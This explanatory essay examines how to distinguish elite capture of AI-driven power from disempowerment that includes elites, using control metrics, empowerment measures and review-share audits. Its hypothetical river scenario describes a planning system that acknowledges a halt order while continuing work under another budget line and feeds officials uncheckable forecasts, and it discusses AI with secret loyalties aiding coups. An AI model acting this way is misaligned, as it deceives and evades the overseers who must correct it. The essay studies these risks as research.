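# How to Tell Elite Capture of AI Power from Human Disempowerment That Includes the Elite

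## Elite capture and joint disempowerment: two outcomes with the same early signs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are taking over work and decisions that only people used to handle, and many researchers expect them to take over much more. If that happens, ordinary citizens could lose much of their influence over governments and companies, because neither would need them anymore. Researchers disagree about where that influence would go. It might pass to the few people who own the AI systems or command the state. Or those people might lose their influence too, so that presidents and billionaires would have no more control over events than anyone else.

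In elite capture, citizens lose leverage while owners, rulers or both gain control over what happens. In joint disempowerment, owners and rulers lose control along with the citizens. Leverage is the ability to get one's interests served because others need one's labor, taxes, votes, money or obedience. The elite consists of owners, whose power rests on capital, including shares in AI companies and computing infrastructure, and rulers, whose power rests on public office or command of the state's force. The two groups are often rivals. A person has control over an outcome to the degree that it would have been different had they wanted something different.

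A remedy for one outcome can worsen the other. Suppose a legislature gives the president a switch that halts every AI system in the government. The switch is a safeguard if operators are losing control of the systems, but it gives the president more power if the president is using them in place of officials and soldiers.

### Why citizens have had leverage, and how AI could remove it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the version of the argument that several later writers answer. It argues that people keep economies and states working in their interest partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting, or refusing to work in certain industries. It puts more weight on institutions' less visible dependence on human labor and thinking, which means they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate. In the United States,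 according to the paper, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and payments for labor have stayed near 60 percent for over a century. For example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer with coffee out of self-interest, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work too.

States have also needed people to work in the economy and the administration, to fund both through taxes, and to serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this need drove states to become more inclusive and responsive. A government that wants a competitive workforce builds schools, and one that wants a motivated army drawn from the whole population has a reason to extend political rights. Even autocrats need some acquiescence. Dean Ball applies the same reasoning to force in *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay for a blog that his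 team at OpenAI runs. He argues that the state's monopoly on force has always depended on soldiers, police and officials whose support the ruler had to keep, and on taxes that people had to be willing to pay.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. AI might become a better choice than human thinking for nearly all tasks at once, including the ones displaced workers would have moved to. Wages would then stop being households' main source of income, and household demand would shrink as a share of the economy. If a union threatened to strike, the employer would have AI ready to replace its members. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care whether wage earners felt represented. Ball adds that autonomous weapons and automated offices would let a state project force and run its bureaucracy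 with the cooperation of far fewer people. No one would have to plan these changes. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, firms that insist on strict human oversight lose out to firms that do not, people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, and companies that profit from automation spend some of the profit on politics that favors more of it.

The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource, usually oil, and so has little need to tax its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues use such states, whose political record is mostly poor, as an illustration. But the families and parties that run oil states have often kept a firm hold on both the government and the oil, so the comparison supports a prediction of elite capture, not one in which the elite loses control too. For owners and rulers to lose control as well, the cause has to be something AI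 can do and oil cannot, such as advising, planning, negotiating and giving orders.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts the gradual scenarios, in which every feedback loop makes the next loss easier and society drifts toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have rarely behaved like that. He expects mobilization and countermobilization, countries that adopt AI at different speeds, and trajectories that branch or turn back. This is a serious objection to any claim that citizens will lose their leverage, but it is much less relevant to who would hold power if they did.

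### One country, three futures

In a hypothetical mid-sized country, AI systems do nearly all the paid work. The government's planning system proposes diverting the largest river to cool a new data center complex. The towns downstream would lose their water.

Under elite capture, the decision belongs to perhaps thirty people: the president, a few ministers, and the founders and main shareholders of two AI companies. They want the complex because it will add to their wealth and to the state's reach. The towns march, vote against it and go on strike, but the strike does no harm to employers, who don't need their labor. Elections continue. In an interview published by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar describes a similar America, where the candidate offering the best material handouts wins, voters go along because they are getting rich, and a handful of oligarchs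 decide foreign policy, investment and what people get to hear. In the imagined country, the thirty families and their circles consume most of the gains, after an allowance for everyone else. One of the founders could still stop the digging within a week if she decided she would rather keep the river and persuaded the president.

Definitions differ on how small the group must be and how permanent its hold. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves its term for a single actor or small group that severely disempowers the majority through a structurally entrenched, self-reinforcing order. Elite capture is broader and would include a reversible advantage held by a few thousand shareholders and officials. Even that would be a large change. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company today earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP, and that over two billion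 people live in electoral democracies.

In another version of this example, the same country has misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims other than those of the people they are meant to serve. The president and all the founders change their minds about the river and order a halt. The planning system acknowledges the order, but work continues under another budget line. Alternatively, the ministers receive forecasts that a halt would cut power to the hospitals, and they cannot check them because every means of checking runs through the same systems. The diversion benefits nobody in the country, and most of what the economy produces goes into more computing. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that thrives by the usual measures while almost all its activity serves AI operations. They call this relative disempowerment as long as people stay comfortable. It becomes absolute when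 AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

Competition between countries can also make everyone lose, even if no AI system has aims of its own. Suppose that every system in the country obeys its operator. The president orders a halt, and the digging stops the same afternoon, but the neighboring country keeps building. Within two years, the AI companies at home have lost their customers, the army's systems have fallen behind, and the president's own party has replaced her with someone who promises to divert the river. Any leader can stop a project, but none can stop the race, so the river would be diverted whatever each of them wanted. The gains go into keeping pace, and nobody holds the power that the leaders have lost. An audit of the AI systems would find nothing wrong in this case, though it would find the fault in the misaligned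 country.

### The dispute about the people at the top

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson agrees that states will have less reason to serve citizens whose labor has no economic value, and that power could become concentrated among a few capital owners, executives and officials without any of them trying to seize it. But he does not see how those few would then lose it without AI misalignment.

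Davidson reasons from how few people are involved and how well informed they could be. He thinks dozens of people control the few countries and companies that lead in AI. If developers have solved alignment, each of these people can have a truthful, superhumanly capable AI adviser that warns them that the present course ends in their own loss of power, and they would have every reason to listen. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and AI could help them strike bargains. Davidson has tried and failed to picture concretely how the process would disempower Trump, Xi and the heads of the AI companies. He also expects income from capital to keep owners powerful. He does not count reliance on AI as a loss of power in itself. Under faithful delegation, a leader hands decisions to a system that keeps pursuing her aims and that she can redirect or recall,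 and she may get more of what she wants as a result.

Davidson guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He calls his notes very rough, and they came from a couple of days' reading, so the figure is best read as a sign of how unconvinced he was.

Davidson also wrote out the best case he could make that the elite would lose power too, and found it more convincing than he had expected. The case depends on there being many competitors. His scenario has about twenty frontier AI companies, several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI products for particular markets. Mildly misaligned systems, with no ambition to seize power, give their users an edge over rivals. The users adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, such as that an AI's own projects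 deserve resources or that nobody needs to care about events twenty years away. They also buy AI products that play down the danger. Those who would rather hold back lose their share unless they use the same systems. Davidson deliberately leaves out any early stage in which a small elite takes over, because he thinks such an elite would be very hard to dislodge. So in his view, the case that the people in charge will also lose power is weaker when there are fewer of them.

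A similar disagreement arose in online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. One commenter argued that owners and politicians should remain aware of what their AI systems do, and able to change it, under three conditions: AI systems mostly refrain from egregious lying and from tampering with measurements, they get no strong property rights before people can trust them, and no war breaks out that could destroy humanity. A co-author of the paper replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of these conditions fully failing. Much of the harm from unethical business involves ruthless optimization without outright lies. AI systems could also hold decision-making power without having formal rights. Awareness would not help much either, because an executive who notices that her company does harm to stay competitive can close a department, but her competitors will continue doing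 the same harm.

The commenter replied that they were still unsure when these effects amount to human disempowerment rather than a concentration of power. Shareholders already understand little of what their companies do, as the co-author had pointed out, but the companies still serve them tolerably well. An economy of AI-run firms should therefore make shareholders enormously rich and free to spend as they like. Something else would have to go wrong for shareholders to lose out too, and the commenter wanted a story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible. The commenter was far from certain that alignment would hold, and put the chance that AI systems able to replace humans would scheme at perhaps 20 percent.

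Each side has an argument the other has not answered. Principals have long been served well by agents they do not understand, and there is no obvious reason this should change when the agents are more capable and at least as loyal. But controlling one's own organization is different from controlling what many organizations produce together. Another participant gave the example of today's AI companies, which continue despite knowing the risks and often say that someone else would continue if they stopped. They may be trapped by competition, or they may just as well want to continue and prefer to blame their rivals. The companies behave the same way in either case, and both sides expect citizens to lose leverage, so measuring that loss more carefully will not show which side is right.

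### Cases in between

The owners of AI companies can lose power while rulers keep it. A government can nationalize an AI company, tax away its profits or take over its data centers. The shareholders then lose out along with the citizens, but people remain firmly in charge, so the outcome is elite capture by rulers alone. Ruined billionaires would therefore not be evidence of joint disempowerment. Owners can also hold power without the rulers, as when ministers sign whatever two or three companies put in front of them.

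A very small group might also displace the rest of the elite. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies several conditions that would make this easier: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's head, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. If this happened, most generals, ministers and billionaires would lose power. The small group would be in control, but to the rest of the elite it would look like joint disempowerment, because their orders would not be carried out and AI systems would serve purposes they didn't recognize.

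*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance of this extreme case, in which fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, at about 23 percent. The pseudonymous post, published in November 2026, is linked to the newsletter of the research organization Forethought. Its estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the author gives wide ranges. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that depend on a company's leader come to only about 8 percent, mainly because a government can see a company growing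 too powerful and has the means to stop it.

The remaining 77 percent includes futures in which power stays widely spread and futures in which an elite of twenty-five or twenty-five thousand captures it, so it is not a forecast of joint disempowerment. Because the estimate assumes alignment is solved, it does not cover the misaligned country with the vanishing river.

An elite could also capture power first and lose it later, so an observer who correctly reported elite capture partway through would still be wrong about the final outcome. A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with AI no longer depends on anyone who might refuse an order, but depends completely on the AI. If the AI is faithful, the ruler is safer from revolt than any predecessor, but if it is misaligned, the people who might have noticed or resisted the problem are already gone. If Davidson is right that a small elite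 with truthful advisers is hard to dislodge, this sequence requires either misalignment or a severe conflict among several such elites.

Finally, leaders might give up control on purpose. This became a public dispute in late 2026 under the name "handoverism". *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* recounts an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, of a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, rejected the idea that he favored surrendering human free will and said that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies and their leaders know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. Handing over decisions is delegation as long as leaders can take them back, but it becomes joint disempowerment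 by consent if they cannot and the systems stop doing what they want.

### The signs that both outcomes share

Most of the changes that would alarm a citizen happen because institutions need people less, which is true in both outcomes. The labor share of national income falls whether a founder controls the AI systems doing the work or nobody does. Strikes lose their force, tax revenue shifts from wages to the profits of AI companies, and armies need fewer recruits. Elections may still take place on schedule, with honest counts, but decide less each time.

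Prosperity does not distinguish the two outcomes either. In Hadshar's scenario, oligarchs rule over contented voters, and Kulveit and colleagues expect strong growth to mask the loss of human influence. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before automation is complete. Wages may therefore be misleading for years, since a decade of increases would be compatible with either outcome, or with neither. The backlash that Jedlička anticipates could also occur in both, because protesters would have lost the same things.

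The two outcomes would look much alike early on, even from inside the offices of the powerful. A president would ask AI systems for advice, drafts and forecasts whether she was consolidating power or losing it. *New 80k problem profile*, a post that introduces the 80,000 Hours article on power concentration, includes the complaint that most takeovers will involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so the distinction will look blurry at the time. An AI system that helps a president push a parliament aside may be serving her, using her, or doing first one and then the other, and the parliament suffers the same defeat in each case.

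## What evidence can separate the two outcomes

In the country with the diverted river, if somebody powerful changed her mind, the digging would stop for good under elite capture but continue under joint disempowerment. Evidence that separates the two outcomes therefore has to show how far events depend on what owners and rulers want. Social scientists worked out most of the tools for this decades before advanced AI.

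### From power to control

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* borrows from him in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors. Both definitions leave out what would have happened anyway, which the political scientist Robert Dahl made central in *The Concept of Power* (1957). Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have done so anyway, so nobody would credit him with power over them. A policeman does have power if he sends traffic left or right at a junction where most cars would have gone straight, because he gets drivers to do something they would not otherwise have done.

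Dahl expressed the idea as a difference between two probabilities. Suppose the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television, and with probability 0.1 if he doesn't. The president's power over that vote through a televised appeal is 0.3. If the two probabilities were equal, his power would be zero, however often the Senate raised taxes.

Holding an office does not guarantee this kind of power. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board that the top executives may dominate, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions send up. A country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Real authority can pass to subordinates without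 any rebellion. A superior who lacks the information to judge a proposal does better to approve it than to risk picking something worse, so the subordinate who has the information effectively decides. An AI system that has read every file and produced every forecast would be an extreme case.

Dahl's subtraction requires knowing what happens when a person does nothing, and powerful people rarely do nothing. For a study of US senators, he therefore compared how often the Senate passes a measure that a senator works for with how often it passes one he works against. Control can be defined in the same form:

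Control = P(outcome | the person seeks it) − P(outcome | the person seeks the opposite), other things equal.

Each P is the probability of the outcome given the condition after the bar. Control is 1 if the person always gets the outcome she seeks and always prevents the one she opposes, and 0 if her wishes make no difference.

Suppose two presidents, Alvarez and Brandt, both want a river diverted. The probability that the diversion happens is 0.90 if Alvarez favors it and 0.10 if she opposes it. Her control is the difference, 0.80. For Brandt the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.65, so her control is 0.05. Someone who counted Brandt's successes would think her powerful, because she gets her diversion 70 percent of the time, but it would happen 65 percent of the time even if she opposed it.

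How much control a ruler has depends on the outcome and the date. In the country caught in a race with its neighbor, the president's control over the digging this week is close to 1, but her control over whether the river still reaches the towns in five years is close to 0. Control also varies by subject. Dahl, March and Nasatir ranked 34 senators by their influence between 1946 and 1954, and Senator Millikin was among the most influential on taxes but among the least on foreign policy. Dahl found no satisfying way to combine different kinds of influence into one scale. A claim that rulers have lost control should therefore specify what they have lost control over, since a government might still direct its police while having no say in how the country uses its energy.

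For a group, the comparison is between what happens when most members want something and what happens when most want the opposite, because a single member may have little control. One voter has almost no control over national policy in any large democracy, and one of thirty oligarchs may not have much either. Comparing groups this way clarifies part of the dispute between Davidson and *Gradual Disempowerment*. Neither of two rival presidents can save her river alone. If both wanted to save their rivers, Davidson would expect them to strike a deal with the help of their AI advisers, which would mean that their joint control is high. If competition would defeat them even then, their joint control is low.

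Under elite capture, owners, rulers or both have a lot of control, while under joint disempowerment neither group does. Citizens have little control in either case, so measuring theirs cannot separate the outcomes. Measuring the elite's control only once is not enough either, because presidents have never controlled most of what their governments do. A low figure in 2030 would mean little without one from 2020 for comparison. Under elite capture, the elite's control should rise as citizens' control falls, while under joint disempowerment both should fall.

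### Getting one's way without being in control

Dahl describes an imaginary XYZ Corporation whose president announces new policies and gets immediate compliance from the top officials, so he seems to run the company. An investigation then finds that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to him.

Suppose a minister rules on 100 projects, and an AI planner recommends 60 of them and advises against the other 40. She has no other source of information, so she adopts all of its advice as her own view. To someone who recorded only her wishes and the results, her control would seem to be 1.00, because all 60 projects she backed went ahead and none of the 40 she opposed did. But if the planner's choices would have gone through whatever she said, her actual control is 0. The record would look the same if everybody obeyed her, because it contains no case where her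 wishes differ from the planner's advice.

This is why the definition says "other things equal". The person's wishes have to vary while the AI's advice stays the same, and that is hard to arrange if AI has shaped those wishes. Dahl had a related difficulty, which he called the problem of the chameleon. His data showed how senators had voted, not what they had worked for beforehand. A senator who waited to see which side was winning and then joined it would look as influential as one who had delivered the votes. A president might likewise announce her support for the diversion because her staff have told her it will go ahead regardless.

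Investigators can look in a few places for wishes that don't come from the AI. A party may have committed itself to a position before any AI system gave advice on the issue. An election or a death may bring someone with different views into an office that keeps the same AI systems. If a leader cooperates, an investigator could also pick some minor decisions at random and have her seek the opposite of what she normally would, without telling her staff or the AI systems which decisions were picked. This would be close to a real experiment, although a leader who gets her way on minor decisions might not get it on major ones.

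It can also help to know who took a position first. Dahl suggested that a record of when each Soviet leader first revealed his position on various issues would show a great deal about who was running things. Logs of when an AI system first proposed a policy and when the minister first favored it could be used the same way. They would not be conclusive, since a faithful system that knows the minister well may propose what she wants before she asks for it.

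The most useful evidence comes from conflict cases, in which the AI's recommendation differs from what the responsible person would want if well informed. A few of these cases reveal more about whether a president is in control than many decisions in which the recommendation matches what she would want.

### Delegation that keeps control and delegation that loses it

Aghion and Tirole model what a superior loses by approving proposals she cannot judge. With probability E, she learns enough to choose for herself, and she picks her favorite project. Otherwise she approves an informed subordinate's favorite, which on average gives her a fraction α of what her own favorite would have given. They call α congruence, a measure of how well the two sets of aims match. If the subordinate is always informed, and we ignore the effort the superior spends getting informed, she receives on average E + (1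 − E)α of the best possible result.

Suppose a minister can judge only 5 percent of the proposals from her AI system. If α is 0.95, she gets about 95 percent of what she could have had. If α is 0.20, she gets 24 percent. The system effectively makes 95 percent of the decisions in both cases, so counting the AI's decisions would not show how much she gets.

A high α is not enough for faithful delegation, because it measures only how well the aims match now. A planning system that favors data centers regardless of what the president wants would suit her only while she favors them too. If she changed her mind, a faithful system would change its proposals.

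In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues for handing over decisions because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. He thinks failing to hand control to such AI could be a grave mistake, and compares some human decision-making in a world that has it to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He cares much less about who makes decisions than about whether they are good for people, or what people would have wanted. The definition of control gives his view considerable support. A president who works through quarreling and badly informed officials might have control of 0.4 over water policy. If a faithful AI system replaced those officials, she might have 0.8 while personally deciding almost nothing.

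A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied beneath Davidson's notes that he should be clearer about whom the government's AI systems would be loyal to. If they are aligned to the US government as an institution, the result is a state in which no human has real power and officials rubber-stamp what the systems produce. If they are aligned to the president personally, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. The co-author illustrates power held in name only with the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the 13th century, the king had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the proceeds. The institution is still named for the monarch, but his views on raising or lowering a tax now make practically no difference.

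Davidson asked in return why the people in office would not see this coming and adjust the systems' goals, and why a system aligned to the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. Another participant pointed out that British kings lost their powers through open conflict. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. If AI followed that precedent, there would be a visible record of leaders who tried to use their powers and failed. But a comfortable president with a persuasive adviser may never try, and I find no reason in the exchange to expect such a record in that case.

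The more serious worry is that nobody could take back the decisions delegated to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Delegation alone does not meet that standard, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The argument is conditional, and the paper does not estimate how likely such a loss of influence is.

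The definition of control also applies to the delegation itself. Here the outcome is that the government replaces its planning system within a year, and the comparison is between a president who wants this and one who wants to keep the system. A president could have control of 0.80 over rivers and almost none over whether the system is replaced. She would then get what she wanted only as long as a system she could not dismiss kept doing what she wanted. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists dependence on AI as one thing that could entrench a small group in power, but the small group also depends on the system if the alternatives to it have disappeared.

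### Human power in bits

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a way to measure power without asking what anyone wants. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes it as the channel capacity between a person's actions and later states of the world, which is the most information, in bits, that her choice of action could carry about what happens next. A switch with four positions that reliably produce four different results gives her 2 bits, since two yes-or-no choices are enough to pick one of four, while a switch connected to nothing gives her 0.

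If the only two actions are backing and opposing the diversion, Alvarez has about 0.53 bits of empowerment and Brandt about 0.002. But empowerment is a channel capacity, so it ignores the direction of the effect. A president whose orders reliably produced the opposite result would have as much empowerment as one whom everybody obeyed, even though her control, as defined above, would be negative.

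Heitzig and Potham instead measure roughly how many goals a person could achieve, allowing for her limited knowledge and reasoning and for how others behave. For each goal, they take the probability V that she would reach it if she had that goal. They raise V to a power ζ greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more than gambles, and add up the resulting values for all the goals to get X. Her power in bits is log₂ X. Someone who could reach any one of 16 goals for certain has an X of 16, and therefore 4 bits of power.

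They then combine everyone's power into one figure, which they propose as an objective for AI systems. Because they don't want an AI system to concentrate power in a few hands, the figure gives most weight to the people with least power:

U = −(Σ X^(−ξ))^η, with ξ at least 1 and η greater than 1.

A small example shows how well this figure distinguishes one powerful person from none. Ten people face 16 possible futures, each person's goal could be any one of them, ζ is 2 and ξ is 1. If nobody has any influence and each future is equally likely, each person gets what she wants with probability 1/16, whatever her goal. Her X is 16 × (1/16)² = 1/16, or −4 bits, and the sum inside the brackets is 10 × 16 = 160.

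Now suppose one of the ten is a dictator who can choose any future. Her X is 16, or 4 bits. The other nine cannot influence or predict her choice, so they stay at −4 bits. The sum is 9 × 16 + 1/16, or about 144.06. A smaller sum means a better score, so adding a dictator improves the score. But the sum would be the same if there were no dictator and all ten people had gained about 0.15 bits each. In a population of a million, adding a dictator would change the sum by only one part in a million.

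A total that gave more weight to the powerful would make the dictator obvious but reveal little about everyone else. The ten separate figures show which outcome has occurred, because either all of them are −4 or one of them is 4. The combined figure is therefore a poor way to find out who is in charge, though this is not a flaw in an objective meant to protect the weak. Calculating any of these figures also requires a model of how each person's actions change the world, and nobody has a reliable one for a whole country. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which also uses an aggregate measured in bits, cautions that such metrics will almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects of power.

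*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination means that someone else holds illegitimate power over a person. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilization, which does not happen if a single dictator decides everything, because the dictator is human. Citizens could be dominated under either elite capture or joint disempowerment, and they could also be well fed and secure under either. Disenfranchisement separates the two outcomes, and testing for it requires checking whether the most powerful people still influence the course of civilization.

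### Sorting the proposed metrics

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for tracking human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They did not design the metrics to separate elite capture from joint disempowerment, and most would move in the same direction under both.

| Proposed metric | Under elite capture | Under joint disempowerment | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
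| AI share of GDP | Rises | Rises | No |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Rises as owners delegate | Rises, and owners cannot redirect the decisions | No |
| Complexity of legislation | Rises; faithful systems explain the law to rulers | Rises; rulers cannot rely on the explanations | No |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security forces | Grows | Grows | No |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Falls | Falls | No |
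| Share of popular content made by AI | Rises | Rises | No |
| Wealth in AI-heavy industries compared with human-centered ones | Shifts toward AI-heavy industries | Shifts toward AI-heavy industries | Only if the data show who can direct the wealth |
| Unsupervised AI spending | May be large, for purposes that owners chose | Large, increasingly for purposes that no owner chose | Only if the data show what the money is for and who could stop it |

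The total amount that AI systems spend without supervision does not by itself show that people have lost control of the money. Davidson points out that an owner could compete by letting her AI systems make as much money as possible with no oversight. If they are faithful to her, she ends up richer. The total would help distinguish the two outcomes only if investigators could separate spending that an owner could stop from spending that she could not.

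The complexity of legislation, which Kulveit and colleagues suggest as a proxy for whether people can understand the law, has a similar weakness. A ruler with a truthful adviser doesn't need to understand a 9,000-page statute as long as it does what she asked for, and a short, readable statute wouldn't help her if the systems that carry it out didn't follow it.

Together, the metrics marked "No" could help detect a general loss of human influence, which should worry anyone who wants to prevent either outcome. But each has a likelihood ratio near 1, meaning that we would be about equally likely to observe it under either outcome. Kulveit and colleagues list a closely related problem as an open research question: how to distinguish AI that usefully extends human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence.

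Most of these metrics describe AI systems or the public, not whether a particular owner or ruler could have changed the result. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms comes closest to the definition of control, because it concerns whether citizens' wishes affect outcomes. Investigators could test whether a head of government's wishes affect outcomes by comparing what happened to the policies she sought with what happened to those she opposed, using only cases where her view of the policy did not come from an AI system. They could also test this for the main shareholders of an AI company. To tell the two outcomes apart, they would have to measure the influence of owners, rulers and citizens separately, on the same decisions and over the same years.

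## Measuring how many decisions people really review

A minister who never looks at what her AI systems recommend will not notice if they start recommending things she would not want. Counting how many decisions people still examine is therefore a sensible early check, and it is fairly easy because many organizations already log who opened a file and who approved it. The count should include only substantive reviews, in which someone with the time, information, competence and authority to change an AI output examines it. For example, it would include a doctor's decision to agree with the software after reading a patient's whole file, but not fifty refusals signed at once.

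### From a list of decisions to a share

The investigator first lists every decision in a fixed period that an AI output helped to settle. Some of these won't look like decisions to the people involved, such as a forecast that determines which projects reach the minister. The investigator should build the list from results, such as contracts signed, payments refused and rivers diverted, because the AI system's own record of what it submitted for approval would omit anything it never submitted.

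She then weights each decision by how much money it involves, how many people it affects and how hard it would be to undo. Suppose AI systems recommend an outcome in 10,000 decisions at a ministry of public works in one month.

| Kind of decision | Number | Weight of each | Substantively reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine permits | 9,600 | 1 | 9,120 |
| Regional grants | 390 | 100 | 195 |
| National projects | 10 | 10,000 | 0 |

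Officials have reviewed 9,315 of the 10,000 decisions, so the minister can truthfully announce a review rate of 93 percent. The weighted share is

Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of decision i, and rᵢ is 1 if somebody reviewed it substantively and 0 if nobody did. For this ministry it is 28,620 / 148,600, or about 19 percent. All ten national projects went ahead without anyone examining them, and the river diversion could be one of them.

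A second ministry with the same caseload leaves every permit to the software, reviews 195 grants, and has its senior staff review all ten national projects. It reviews only 2 percent of its decisions, but its weighted share is 80 percent.

The weights are a matter of judgment, and they can change the result a great deal. If a national project counted for 1,000 permits instead of 10,000, the first ministry's share would be 49 percent. The investigator should therefore fix the weights before she sees any review data. She should also publish the separate share for each kind of decision, so that readers can see that nobody reviewed any of the ten national projects, whatever the weights.

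Checking thousands of reviews would take too long, so she checks a sample. A simple random sample of 600 decisions would miss all ten national projects more than half the time. For the same effort, she could instead check all ten projects, 190 grants and 400 permits. If 95 percent of the sampled permits had received a substantive review, the true figure for all 9,600 permits would probably be within about two percentage points of that.

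For each decision in the sample, the investigator looks for evidence that the reviewer had enough time, information, competence and authority. She compares how long the reviewer had the file open with how long a competent person needs to work through a similar case unaided. She also checks whether the reviewer consulted anything besides the AI system's own summary, because a minister could spend two hours on a file that an AI planning system wrote and still have no independent way to tell whether it was accurate. She can test competence by asking the reviewer to explain the decision and say what would have changed it. To judge authority, she finds out what happened to colleagues who changed a result. If any of the four conditions is missing, she counts the decision as unreviewed.

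Finally, she reports the shares separately for frontline staff, managers and the top group. For the top group, she includes only decisions whose stakes exceed a fixed threshold, which stays the same every year. Counting only the decisions that reached the president would be misleading, because a president who received three files a year and read them all would score 100 percent.

### Legal tests of a real review

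European law has had to define what counts as a real review because organizations can avoid some legal duties by adding a person to the process. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law authorizes. A company might hope to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve" on each automated decision.

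Under European data-protection guidance on Article 22, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. Organizations should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage it happens. Those records would give an investigator much of what she needs. The guidance sets no minimum time for a review.

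The SCHUFA case extended the article to decisions that one organization prepares and another signs. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay loans. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company explained its methods in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (CJEU, 2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also feared a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation if it had not made the decision, and the bank lacked the information to give her one.

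A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding about what banks do. An investigator can apply the same reasoning to a planning system that supposedly only advises a government, by looking at what the government does with the advice. But a high rate of agreement does not prove that nobody reviewed the advice, since careful reviewers will also agree with a system that is usually right.

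Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on them too much, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the new dates for high-risk duties are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products.

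The guidance on Article 22 covers whether a person really took part in a decision, and Article 14 covers whether the system allows people to step in. Both matter for telling elite capture from joint disempowerment, because a leader who has stopped reviewing decisions may or may not be able to start again.

### Signatures without review

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the American health insurer Cigna refused to pay for certain tests and treatments. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx, checked each patient's diagnosis against a list of the conditions for which the company considered the procedure acceptable. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing any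 patient records. One former doctor said signing fifty took about ten seconds.

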